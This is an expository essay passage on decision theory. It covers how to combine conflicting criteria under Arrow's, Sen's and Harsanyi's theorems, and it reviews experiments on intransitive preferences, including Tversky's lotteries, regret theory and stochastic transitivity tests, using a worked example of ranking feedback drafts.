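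Hurley raised a similar objection for values within one person. Supervenience allows the overall verdict to depend on any descriptive feature of the options, and some features may change the weights of the criteria. In Hurley's example, the best state of affairs is usually the one with the greatest total welfare, but equality takes priority when pursuing total welfare would leave someone below a minimum level of resources, or a disabled person below a minimum level of welfare. So two pairs of options can be the same in total welfare and equality but deserve different verdicts. Morreau similarly sees no reason why fit and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics.

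Hedden and Nebel reply that such cases show only that the list of criteria is incomplete. Their slogan is "apparent nonneutrality indicates nonfundamentality". If it matters how many people fall below the minimum, that number is another criterion. If simplicity counts for more in physics, some deeper virtue that applies equally to both fields should explain why.

The same dispute could arise about the reader. She may care more about kindness when the essay is her first than when it is her fiftieth. A draft is no better for being a reply to a first essay, so this doesn't look like a criterion. Hedden and Nebel could say that she really cares about whether the feedback will keep her writing, and that kindness helps more with this at the start.

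Hedden and Nebel acknowledge that adding criteria can save neutrality but undermine richness, the other condition the theorem requires. New criteria often depend on old ones, as the number of people below a minimum depends on everyone's welfare. The rankings then can't vary independently, so the collection of profiles may no longer be rich.

The objection is weaker when the choices are alike. Morreau suggests that within one scientific field, treating similar cases the same way is part of what makes a procedure principled. If the reader compares many answers to one question about one essay, her circumstances don't change from pair to pair, so neutrality seems a fair demand. Neutrality is much less plausible across all the questions she might ask.

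### Harmless dictators and criteria with a sweet spot

Non-Dictatorship also needs careful interpretation when there is only one profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Aanund Hylland's footnote that a dictator in that setting is just someone whose preferences match the social ones. The procedure may have been perfectly democratic, and one person happened to be on the winning side every time.

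This can easily happen with criteria. If the reader ranks the drafts B, A, C for kindness, a majority of her criteria ranks them A, B, C, which is also her accuracy ranking. Accuracy is then a dictator by the single-profile definition, although it had only one vote in three. This can even happen across many profiles. If shorter drafts were always less accurate, accuracy and brevity would cancel out in every comparison, and the majority ranking would always match the kindness ranking.

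In a rich profile, however, a dictator is no longer harmless. Such a profile includes pairs of drafts where kindness favours one and every other criterion favours the other. If kindness decides those pairs too, it overrides all the other criteria. Hylland's point therefore makes single-profile theorems harmless only where the options are not varied enough to bring the dictator into conflict with every other criterion.

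Weak Pareto is the hardest condition to fault. One possible objection is that some qualities are best in moderation. The reader may like short feedback but not a single word, so a draft could be briefer, kinder and more accurate than another and still be too short to be better overall. Hedden and Nebel would redescribe the criterion as closeness to the ideal length, so that the draft that is too short is no longer better on every criterion.

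Independence is more doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have said little in its defence, and one objection is that other available options may be relevant, in the ordinary sense, to how two options should be ranked. But rules that violate Independence can be unstable. Gordienko and colleagues averaged the ranks of the 15 most accurate models across accuracy, running time and length of output, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this could reverse the order of two of the original models. A person whose preferences worked this way could change her mind about drafts A and B because someone showed her a third.

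Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, explains that Arrow's Independence requires both ignoring other options when comparing two and using only rankings. A person can accept the first requirement and reject the second if her criteria also provide scores.

### Scores instead of rankings

Suppose the reader scores the drafts in a way that matches her original rankings:

| Draft | Accuracy | Kindness | Brevity | Sum | Sum with kindness doubled |
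|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 21 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 26 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 | 23 |

If she adds the scores, A wins and the cycle is gone. But if she had marked kindness out of 20 instead of 10, doubling every kindness score, B would win, even though the drafts and her ranking of them on each criterion would be the same.

If accuracy and brevity count equally and a point of kindness is worth k points of either, the totals are 15 + 3k for A, 8 + 9k for B and 11 + 6k for C. A comes first when k is below 7/6, and B comes first when it is above. The choice therefore depends on k, which is not in any of the three columns of scores.

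Amartya Sen worked out the general conditions under which scores avoid Arrow's result. He started from the changes to the numbers that preserve their meaning, such as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A rule must give the same overall ranking before and after any such change. The less information the numbers carry, the more changes are permitted and the fewer rules meet this requirement.

| What the scores mean | Changes that make no difference | A rule that passes |
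|---|---|---|
| Only the order on each criterion | Any change that preserves order, separately for each criterion | None |
| The sizes of gaps within each criterion | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, separately for each criterion | None |
| The sizes of gaps, comparable across criteria | Multiplying all scores by the same positive number, and adding a separate constant for each criterion | Highest sum |
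| Levels, comparable across criteria | The same order-preserving change for all criteria | Best worst score |
| Ratios within each criterion, with no negative scores | Multiplying by a positive number, separately for each criterion | Highest product |

Arrow's theorem still applies in the second row, which is surprising because the sizes of gaps seem to be what rankings lack. A rule that compares only two drafts at a time cannot use those sizes. A and B score 9 and 6 for accuracy. Dividing by 3 and adding 98 turns these scores into 101 and 100, and a similar change could turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. If such changes make no difference to the rule, it can use only the fact that A's score is higher, which is all that a ranking provides. Sen concluded that measuring the strength of preferences helps only if the strengths are also comparable.

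To add her scores for accuracy and kindness, the reader needs to know only how much accuracy she would give up for a given gain in kindness. She doesn't have to judge that a draft is more accurate than it is kind. Such comparisons can sound absurd. Okasha finds it hard to see what could justify saying that one theory's accuracy is less than another's simplicity, and Hedden and Nebel say much the same about comparing someone's knowledge with their pleasure.

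Multiplying the scores avoids even this comparison of units. The products for A, B and C are 162, 108 and 108, and doubling the kindness scores doubles all three, so A still ranks first. The ranking depends on percentage changes. Moving from B to A raises accuracy by half, cuts kindness by two thirds and triples brevity, which multiplies the product by 1.5. Okasha gives the scientific example of Bayesians, who rank hypotheses by multiplying how probable each was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence.

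However, the product rule requires a meaningful zero. If the reader measured kindness from the level of the least kind draft, the kindness scores would be 0, 6 and 3, the products would be 0, 72 and 54, and B would win. The rule also requires deciding how important each quality is. Giving kindness more weight by squaring its original scores before multiplying produces 486, 972 and 648, so B wins again. Both the plain and squared versions pass Sen's test.

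Using grades instead of rankings is another way to avoid Arrow's result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, once these are restated for grades. If we treat the reader's scores as grades, all three drafts have a median of 6, so they tie. This rule doesn't require measuring the gaps between grades, but "good" must mean the same for kindness as for accuracy. If each criterion has its own threshold for "good", the grades may contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's then applies.

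Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists who share the same criteria can weigh them differently without being irrational, because there are many acceptable rules and no neutral way to choose between them. Arrow's theorem seemed to show that no rule is acceptable. Okasha concludes that richer scores make many rules acceptable again but still leave scientists without a neutral way to choose between them, and this applies equally to the reader.

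### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

A well-known argument for adding scores comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem is about people whose preferences over lotteries follow expected utility theory, but it can also be applied to one person's criteria. It then makes three assumptions. First, each criterion ranks lotteries over the options by expected utility. Second, the person's overall preferences also rank the lotteries by expected utility, using a separate utility function. Third, she is indifferent between any two lotteries that are equally good on every criterion. If all three hold, her overall utility must be a weighted sum of the criteria's utilities, plus a constant.

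The third assumption means that a lottery's overall utility can depend only on its expected utility on each criterion. A fair coin toss between two lotteries has the average of their expected utilities on each criterion and the average of their overall utilities. A biased coin gives the corresponding weighted averages. So overall utility must be a function of the criteria's utilities that preserves weighted averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does this. If improving one criterion while leaving the others unchanged is always an improvement overall, all the weights can be positive.

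If the reader's kindness scores are expected utilities, C's score of 6, halfway between A's 3 and B's 9, means that she is indifferent, judging by kindness alone, between receiving C for certain and tossing a fair coin between A and B.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Both sums in the reader's table satisfy it, one with equal weights and the other with double weight on kindness, but a different draft scores highest under each. Her choices among lotteries over sufficiently varied drafts could reveal her weights, but only if she already has overall preferences that follow expected utility theory, as the theorem assumes. The theorem specifies the form a consistent overall view must take, but it cannot produce one for her if her criteria are still in conflict.

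Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't contradict Arrow's or Sen's results. Those results concern a rule that must work across many profiles of preferences, whereas Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single profile and lets the weights differ from one profile to the next. The theorem does make a strong assumption, which is that accuracy, kindness and brevity each rank every gamble over drafts. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a coin toss between a warm reply and a cold one is as kind as a lukewarm reply.

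### Criteria measured on different kinds of scale

Sen's table assumes that everything being combined is measured on the same kind of scale. This is reasonable for the welfare of different people but less so for one person's criteria. The reader could count the errors and words in a draft, and both counts have a true zero, but she may only be able to rank drafts by kindness.

Anna Khmelnitskaya proved an impossibility theorem for such mixtures, and Hedden and Nebel adapt it to criteria. It applies when the criteria fall into two or more groups and no comparisons are possible between groups. Each group may use any of seven types of scale, which cover rankings, gaps and ratios with various degrees of comparability inside the group. The rule for ranking options overall must meet versions of Unrestricted Domain, Independence and Weak Pareto. It must treat options as equal if they score the same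 on every criterion, and ignore permitted changes of scale. It must also be continuous, so that if one option is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in the scores. The theorem shows that the overall ranking then depends on one group alone, and the other criteria do not even break ties.

To see why, suppose accuracy and kindness are measured on unrelated scales, and a reference draft scores zero on both. All seven types of scale permit multiplying a criterion's scores by a positive number. This can turn the scores of any draft with positive accuracy and negative kindness into those of any other such draft, so all of these drafts must compare with the reference draft in the same way. They cannot all be exactly as good as the reference draft, because some of them beat others on both criteria.

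Suppose every draft that is more accurate and less kind than the reference draft is better than it. Then the smallest gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of kindness. Now take a draft that is equally accurate but less kind. If it were worse than the reference draft, then by continuity a small enough gain in accuracy would not make it better, which contradicts the assumption. So kindness makes no difference in that comparison. If the more accurate, less kind drafts are all worse instead, the same argument with the roles reversed shows that accuracy makes no difference. The full proof extends this to every pair of options.

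The product rule is not a way around this theorem, because it requires non-negative scores on a ratio scale for every criterion. Giving up continuity allows lexical priority, so kindness could at least break ties. Hedden and Nebel consider lexical priority too extreme for many concepts, since a tiny difference on one criterion could outweigh enormous differences on the others.

They reject the requirement to ignore permitted changes of scale. Nobody's preferences should depend on whether they measure weight in pounds or kilograms, but we cannot tell from a list of numbers alone whether the unit changed or the thing measured did. If the measured lengths of some objects all double, the objects may be twice as long, or someone may have switched from inches to half-inches.

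Hedden and Nebel therefore replace the numbers with the amounts they stand for, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5. The requirement then means that preferences must stay the same even when the actual amounts change in certain ways, and Hedden and Nebel see little reason to accept that in general.

The reader's doubled kindness scores are an example. If she has only changed her marking scheme, each new point represents half as much kindness as an old one, so she should halve the weight she gives each point, and A still wins. B wins in the table because she kept the old weight for the new unit. If the drafts had actually become twice as kind by her own standard, it would be fine for her to switch to B.

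Without the requirement, many rules are possible. She could treat ten fewer errors as worth the same as a hundred fewer words, assign a number to each grade of kindness, and add everything up. Hedden and Nebel give an abstract rule of this type only to show that criteria on different scales can be combined. They do not recommend it for any particular concept, and they accept that for some concepts there may be no fact about which rule is correct.

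This seems a good answer to the claim that no sensible rule exists, but it doesn't explain where the reader's numbers come from. If she can only rank the grades of kindness, the number attached to each grade must express how much that grade matters to her overall. She may know this, but she can't learn it from the kindness ranking or from the counts of errors and words.

### What survives of the impossibility

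Arrow's conclusion holds for a person whose criteria only rank the options, who faces sufficiently varied options, and who must resolve the same pattern of conflict the same way each time. If she always ranks all the options consistently, and follows her criteria when they agree, one criterion must override all the others. This does not require that her criteria could rank the same options differently, so she cannot avoid the result by objecting that, for example, a text's length is fixed. The clearest ways to avoid it are to let the balance between her criteria vary with the circumstances, or to know more about the options than their order.

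Many people probably know more than how each criterion ranks their options. Someone who would accept one extra factual slip for a much kinder reply, but not five, is using information that the two rankings don't contain. The theorem therefore shows only that the rankings of a person with conflicting criteria don't determine a utility function, not that she has none. The results on scales show that separate scores for each criterion don't determine one either. Both the rankings and the scores leave out how she trades one criterion against another.

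The reader's trade-off rates may also be only partly settled. Suppose she is sure that a point of kindness is worth between 1.1 and 1.5 points of accuracy or brevity, but can't be more precise. Every rate in that range puts B above C. Rates below 7/6 put A first and rates above 4/3 put A last, so her rates don't determine how A compares with either of the others. This leaves her without a complete ranking, though her preferences contain no cycle.

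Even with every score the reader gave, a value learner would still have to learn these rates from her choices. It could do so only if she applied roughly the same rates across comparisons.

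## How people compare options, and which methods produce cycles

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) contrasts two ways of choosing between options. The first is to add up each option's merits on every criterion and pick the option with the higher total. The second is to see how far apart the options are on each criterion in turn, and then weigh the differences against each other. Someone who uses the first method applies the same trade-off rates in every comparison, but people may not choose this way.

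If a person scores each option separately, their choices cannot form a cycle except through noise, however they arrive at the scores. Comparing options criterion by criterion can produce cycles, but it has practical advantages. It is easier to judge how much kinder one draft is than another than to combine a draft's kindness and accuracy into one number. A draft that is slightly better in every respect stands out at once. People can also ignore differences that roughly cancel out. In Tversky's example, a house buyer decides that differences in style and location offset each other, and then only has to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

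Tversky expected how people compare options to depend on how the options are presented. He thought voters would be more likely to give each candidate an overall score if each candidate covered all the issues in a separate speech, and more likely to compare the differences between candidates if they heard all the candidates on one issue at a time.

### Ignoring small differences

The simplest procedure that produces cycles is a lexicographic semiorder. The person chooses by the more important criterion if the options differ on it by more than a threshold, and otherwise by the second criterion. For example, because IQ tests are unreliable, an employer who cares most about intelligence might treat two applicants within three IQ points of each other as equally intelligent and hire the more experienced one.

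Tversky designed five lotteries to catch people who choose this way:

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so participants could not calculate the average payouts. A difference of 25 cents in the prize was obvious, but a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning was hard to see. Tversky therefore expected some participants to go by the prize when two lotteries were close together in the list. When the lotteries were far apart, he expected the difference in the chance of winning to be too large to ignore, and that difference favoured the lottery with the higher average payout.

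Suppose a person's threshold is 2/24. She chooses by the prize when two lotteries are one or two steps apart, and by the chance of winning when they are three or four steps apart. She prefers a to b and b to d because of the prizes, but d to a because d's chance of winning is 3/24 higher. Five of the ten possible sets of three lotteries produce a cycle.

With a threshold below 1/24, she would always choose by the chance of winning and rank the lotteries e, d, c, b, a. With a threshold of 4/24 or more, she would always choose by the prize and rank them a, b, c, d, e. A cycle appears only if the difference in the chance of winning between neighboring lotteries is within her threshold and the difference between a and e exceeds it. Because thresholds differ between people, Tversky used a preliminary session to find participants who seemed to switch from prizes to chances somewhere along the list.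 In a separate comparison, the switch was less common when the steps in the chance of winning were twice as large, or when the steps in the prize were smaller.

*Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) describes a later rule of this type, the priority heuristic, which sets the threshold for probabilities at 10 percentage points. In Tversky's list, the probabilities of options two steps apart differ by 8.3 points and those of options three steps apart by 12.5, so this rule produces the same cycles as a threshold of 2/24.

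Tversky thought the same thing happens outside the laboratory. In his example, a man intends to buy the basic version of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering for $78, since the extra cost seems negligible next to the price of the car. He then adds a radio for $47, power brakes for $64, and so on until the price reaches $2,593. At that point he may prefer the basic car, because $504 is too much for the extras together.

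### Weighing every difference

A lexicographic semiorder discards information, since only one criterion counts in each choice. Tversky's additive difference model shows that cycles can arise even when a person takes everything into account. She prefers x to y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0

Here u₁(x) is the value of x on the first criterion, and φ₁ gives the weight of a difference on that criterion in the decision. Larger differences carry more weight, and a disadvantage counts as much as an advantage of the same size.

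If each function multiplies the difference by a constant, the sum equals a weighted total for x minus a weighted total for y. The result is the same as if the person had scored each option separately, so there can be no cycle. Other functions can produce cycles, as with the scores that the reader gave her three drafts (9, 3 and 6 for A; 6, 9 and 2 for B; and 2, 6 and 9 for C). The last three columns give the sums of the differences, their squares and their square roots, with each difference's plus or minus sign kept.

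| Comparison | Accuracy | Kindness | Brevity | Plain sum | Squares | Square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +3 | −6 | +4 | +1, so A | −11, so B | +1.28, so A |
| B minus C | +4 | +3 | −7 | 0, a tie | −24, so C | +1.09, so B |
| C minus A | −7 | +3 | +3 | −1, so A | −31, so A | +0.82, so C |

The plain sum ranks A first and the other two equal. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so she prefers B to A, A to C and C to B. Taking square roots gives large differences less weight, so the number of criteria on which a draft is better matters more, and the cycle reverses. She got the same reversed cycle by following a majority of her criteria, which is the extreme case where every difference counts equally.

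Tversky proved that the model avoids cycles only in restricted cases, which depend on the number of criteria:

- With one criterion, preferences are always transitive.
- With two, they are transitive only if the two functions are the same apart from a change of unit, so that φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive number t.
- With three or more, they are transitive only if every function multiplies the difference by a constant.

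With two criteria and the same function for both, the option with the larger advantage wins whatever the function's shape, just as it would if the plain differences were added up. With three criteria, one large difference may compete with two smaller ones, as in the table, and the shape of the function then matters. The theorem implies that if even one of three functions is curved, some of the possible options must form a cycle, though the person may never encounter those options.

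A lexicographic semiorder is another extreme case, in which one function stays at zero up to the threshold and then jumps. Tversky's lotteries have only two criteria, prize and chance of winning, so choices among them can cycle only if people treat differences in prize unlike differences in chance, in a way that a change of unit cannot explain.

### A gradual version for Tversky's lotteries

Tversky did not say what the functions look like. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, make the model specific enough to fit to choices among the five lotteries. Two lotteries that are d steps apart in the list differ by d steps in both prize and chance of winning. The net advantage of the lottery with the higher prize therefore depends only on d, and Ranyard and colleagues assume that it follows a straight line:

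net advantage = a₀ + a₁d

The logistic function turns this into the probability of choosing the higher prize. The line crosses zero at d = −a₀/a₁. If that point lies between 1 and 4, the person usually chooses the higher prize on one side of it and the better chance of winning on the other, so her majority choices form a cycle. Otherwise, her majority choices form a ranking.

A straight line can produce cycles without contradicting Tversky's theorem that multiplying differences by constants cannot, because the line describes only gaps of one to four steps. With no gap, the net advantage must be zero, so unless a₀ is zero, the weight given to prizes or chances must be curved somewhere below one step.

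Ranyard and colleagues compare this model with one in which the net advantage jumps from one value to another at a threshold, as in a lexicographic semiorder with noise. The table shows the chance of choosing the higher prize under each model, using their estimates for one of Tversky's participants.

| Steps apart | Gradual model (a₀ = 2.52, a₁ = −0.98) | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 74% |
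| 2 | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% |

Both models predict the same cycles, because in both the person switches from choosing by the prize to choosing by the chance of winning between two and three steps. They differ in how the percentages change on either side of the switch. This difference does not settle which model is right, since a person whose threshold varied from one choice to the next would also show a gradual decline.

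### Regret

Economists developed a similar idea for choices under uncertainty. In regret theory, which Bell and, separately, Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, a person judges each possible outcome against what she would have received had she chosen differently. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, express this with a function ψ(x, y) that measures how she feels about getting x when the other option would have paid y. It is positive if x is larger and negative if x is smaller, and ψ(y, x) = −ψ(x, y). She chooses the option for which the probability-weighted average of ψ is positive.

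The theory usually assumes regret aversion, which means that one large gap matters more than two smaller gaps that make it up. In symbols, ψ(x, z) > ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) whenever x > y > z. Squaring the difference between the two payouts, and keeping its sign, has this property. Consider three lotteries that depend on the same roll of a die:

| Lottery | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $8 | $4 | $0 |
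| Y | $0 | $8 | $4 |
| Z | $4 | $0 | $8 |

X leaves her $8 better off than Y on a roll of 1 or 2, and $4 worse off on any other roll. The average of ψ is (64 − 16 − 16)/3, or about 10.7, so she chooses X over Y. The gaps between Y and Z and between Z and X are the same but fall on different rolls, so she also chooses Y over Z and Z over X.

All three lotteries offer equal chances of $8, $4 and nothing, so anyone who values a lottery only by its prizes and their probabilities must be indifferent among the three. A regret-averse person's choices also depend on which roll pays which prize, so an experimenter could change them by rearranging the prizes within one lottery without altering its odds. Her preference between the lotteries would disappear if a separate die determined each lottery's payout.

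These lotteries also show that, under this rule, she can avoid cycles only if she maximises expected utility. For any three prizes arranged in this way, she either has a cycle or is indifferent in all three comparisons. If she is always indifferent, then ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) for all prizes. Setting u(x) = ψ(x, 0) then gives ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), so she maximises expected utility. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, argue for the same conclusion when people do not simply average their regrets, though Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found counterexamples to one of the paper's propositions.

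Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) classify regret theory as an additive difference model. The possible rolls serve as the criteria and their probabilities as the weights. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014) note that cycles can also occur if a large gap matters less than the smaller gaps that make it up do together, but that explaining the usual departures from expected utility requires regret aversion. If we take the square roots of the gaps instead of squaring them, the cycle among X, Y and Z reverses. It also reverses for someone who picks whichever lottery is more likely to pay more, since Y pays more than X on four of the six rolls.

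Regret may matter less when the stakes are high. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) find it plausible that the gap between $8 and nothing feels disproportionately large, but much less plausible that the gap between $8,000 and nothing does. They suggest that cycles partly reflect a lack of careful thought, and that people are more likely to think carefully about large decisions. But they also prove that if people average their regrets, any cycle implies cycles both among similar lotteries and among lotteries that are far apart. Confining cycles to small decisions therefore requires a more complicated version of the theory.

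### Changing the criterion

The reader who picks one criterion at random for each comparison also has cyclic majorities, but only because her choices follow different transitive rankings. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) illustrate this in *Transitivity of Preferences* with a student who offers his adviser two meeting places at a time. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, but the pattern makes the student doubt that she is rational.

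In this process, the chance of choosing A over B, p(A,B), is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so their percentages cannot add up to more than 200%. This is equivalent to the triangle inequality, p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1. The adviser's percentages add up to exactly 200%, as do the reader's 65%, 80% and 55%, so neither cycle could be any stronger on average.

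The other processes can exceed 200%. Someone who applied a lexicographic semiorder without error would repeat her cycle every time, so the chances of its three choices would total 300%. In the gradual model for Tversky's participant, the chances of choosing a over b, b over d and d over a are 82%, 64% and 60%, which total 206%. But an additive difference process with weaker preferences can stay below 200%, so a total within the limit does not show that a person is switching between rankings.

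The limit applies only if the options don't affect which criterion she uses. *Risky decision making* raises the possibility that people use different decision rules for different choice problems. In the holiday example from Leibo and colleagues, each comparison brings out a different side of a person. This person would give the same cyclic answers every time, even though each side could rank the options consistently.

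How often cycles appear also depends on how long a person keeps using the same criterion. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts the assumption that people draw a new ranking for every choice with the assumption that they keep one set of preferences throughout a block of choices and sometimes make errors. If the reader drew a new criterion for each choice, she would give cyclic answers in about 32% of passes through the three pairs. If she kept one criterion for a whole pass and made no errors, she would never give cyclic answers. Keeping one criterion would also make her answers depend on each other. After choosing B over A, which only kindness favours, she would be certain to choose B over C, but after choosing A over B, she would choose B over C only 69% of the time. Over many passes, the percentages for each pair would be the same under both assumptions.

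### Telling the processes apart

If a person scores options separately, with noise that depends only on the difference between the scores, her choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a stronger condition than the absence of majority cycles. For example, if she chooses A over B 65% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, she must choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because the gap between the scores of A and C is at least as large as either of the other gaps. Tversky showed that, with three or more criteria, if an additive difference process with the same kind of noise never produces a majority cycle, it must also satisfy this condition.

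Real choices may break the strong condition without any cycle. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives the example of someone who chooses a trip to Rome over a trip to Paris half the time. She would always take Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but would still choose Rome plus a dollar over Paris only about half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires her to choose Rome plus a dollar over Paris every time. The extra dollar is easy to value when the trips are otherwise the same, but it hardly matters when the cities differ. A failure of the strong condition is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences.

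If someone follows a lexicographic semiorder and picks lottery d over lottery a because d's chance of winning is higher by more than her threshold, raising a's prize should never change her choice. Under the additive difference model, a large enough prize could compensate for a's lower chance of winning and lead her to pick a.

Birnbaum and Bahra use another prediction, which they call interactive independence. Suppose one lottery pays $100 or nothing, another pays $40 or $20, and both have the same chance of paying the higher amount. Under a lexicographic semiorder, that shared chance cannot affect the choice, because the lotteries don't differ in it. Someone who chose by average payout would switch to the first lottery once the shared chance rose above 25%. An additive difference model that treats the two prizes and the chance as separate criteria also rules out a switch, but regret theory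 allows one, because the chance determines the weight of each possible regret.

Birnbaum and Bahra also point out that a person's thresholds should stay the same across sets of lotteries. If her choices in one set show how large a difference in probability she ignores, and her choices in another show how large a difference in the lower prize she ignores, then the two thresholds together predict her choices in a third set where both vary. Testing this prediction guards against explaining every cycle by picking a new threshold after the fact.

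How often a person chooses one option over another can make cyclic preferences look transitive, or transitive preferences look intransitive. Birnbaum describes someone who follows one cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time, and the ranking X, Y, Z the rest of the time. She chooses X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z two thirds of the time each, so she seems to have a noisy ranking, though her preferences are cyclic most of the time. Someone else always prefers X to Y to Z but makes errors in 10% of choices between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z. Her choices violate the triangle inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, although her ranking never changes. To tell these two people apart, an experimenter would have to ask the same questions more than once in a session and look at which answers occur together.

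## Experiments on whether individual preferences are intransitive

People with transitive preferences sometimes give cyclic answers. Suppose a person always ranks three drafts in the order A, B, C but gives the wrong answer in 20% of comparisons. If she answers the same question twice, she contradicts herself 32% of the time, which is how often the people who judged AI answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their judgments. In a single pass through the three pairs, her answers form a cycle 16% of the time. Most of these cycles (12.8% of passes) come from one error, choosing C over A, and the rest (3.2%) come from getting only that comparison right. One cyclic set of answers is therefore weak evidence that a person's preferences are cyclic.

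### Cycles in a single pass

In the earliest well-known experiment, May asked 62 students to choose between three possible marriage partners, two at a time, seeing each pair once. The partners ranked x, y, z for intelligence; y, z, x for looks; and z, x, y for wealth, the same profile as the reader's three drafts. Seventeen students (27%) preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. In each pair, the partner they preferred ranked higher on two of the three criteria. No student gave the reverse cycle.

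Coin-tossing would also produce cycles in 25% of passes, but each cycle would occur as often as its reverse. Economists later relied on the same reasoning to test regret theory. In an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 28 people gave one cycle and only one gave the reverse.

Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, explain why such an imbalance between cycles is not conclusive. A single error turns three of the six possible rankings into one cycle and the other three into the reverse cycle. In an experiment by Starmer and Sugden, ten people gave one cycle and three gave the other, but 59 people gave rankings one error away from the more common cycle and only 18 gave rankings one error away from the rarer one. If everyone had a ranking and all errors were equally likely, we would expect about the imbalance they found. The same explanation could account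 for some of the imbalance among May's students.

### Two tests for repeated choices

If each person answers the same questions many times, an experimenter can calculate how often that person chooses each option over each of the others. Researchers have used two conditions on these percentages to test whether preferences are transitive.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she also chooses A over C at least half the time. Anyone with one fixed ranking meets this condition as long as she errs in fewer than half of her choices between each pair of options. Someone who switches between rankings but makes no errors must satisfy the triangle inequality from the previous section, p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1. With up to five options, any choice frequencies that satisfy this inequality for every three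 options could come from switching between rankings without error.

Whether the reader with three drafts counts as having intransitive preferences depends on the test. She chooses A over B 65% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, but A over C only 45% of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, so an experimenter using that condition would call her preferences intransitive. Her choices just satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.65 + 0.80 − 0.45 equals the maximum of 1, so an experimenter using that condition would conclude that transitive rankings could explain them.

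Conversely, a person can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. An example is the person in the previous section who always ranks X, Y, Z but errs more often between X and Z than in her other choices. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026) points out that meeting either condition does not imply meeting the other.

With five options, a person is unlikely to meet either condition by chance. Majority choices over the ten pairs can form 1,024 patterns, and only 120 of these (12%) are rankings. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) reports that only 5% of all possible sets of percentages satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options.

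### Tversky's eight participants

Tversky used weak stochastic transitivity to test for cycles among the five lotteries described in the previous section. He invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and selected eight who mostly chose the higher prize when two lotteries were neighbours in the list, but the better chance of winning when the lotteries were at opposite ends. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair 20 times. Tversky mixed in other lotteries so that the students would not remember their earlier answers.

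Six of the eight participants had majority cycles, all in the expected direction, and Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them. Participant 3 chose a over d in 12 of 20 choices, d over e in all 20, and e over a in 15. These choices are hard to explain by a ranking that changes from one choice to the next. If this person always ranked d above e, every ranking that put a above d also put a above e, so they should have chosen a over e at least 60% of the time. They did so only 25% of the time.

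Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's test in 1985. Tversky measured how far each person's percentages were from the nearest ones that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, then tested whether chance could explain the gap. He used a standard distribution that applies when a hypothesis fixes the percentages at exact values, but weak stochastic transitivity only limits them, so a different distribution applies. With the correction, only one participant's violation was statistically significant. The correction attracted little notice. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

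Regenwetter and colleagues also tested the triangle inequality on the same data. Six of the eight participants violated it, but the violation was clearly significant only for participant 3 and borderline for participant 6. Mixtures of transitive rankings could therefore explain the choices of at least six of the eight participants.

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober reached a different result in 2014 using Bayes factors, which compare how probable the observed choices are under two models. Ranyard and colleagues report that the pair found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six participants and against the triangle inequality for three. Ranyard and colleagues used a more accurate significance test than Iverson and Falmagne's and found significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity for three participants.

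| Analysis of Tversky's data | Condition | Participants who violate it, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
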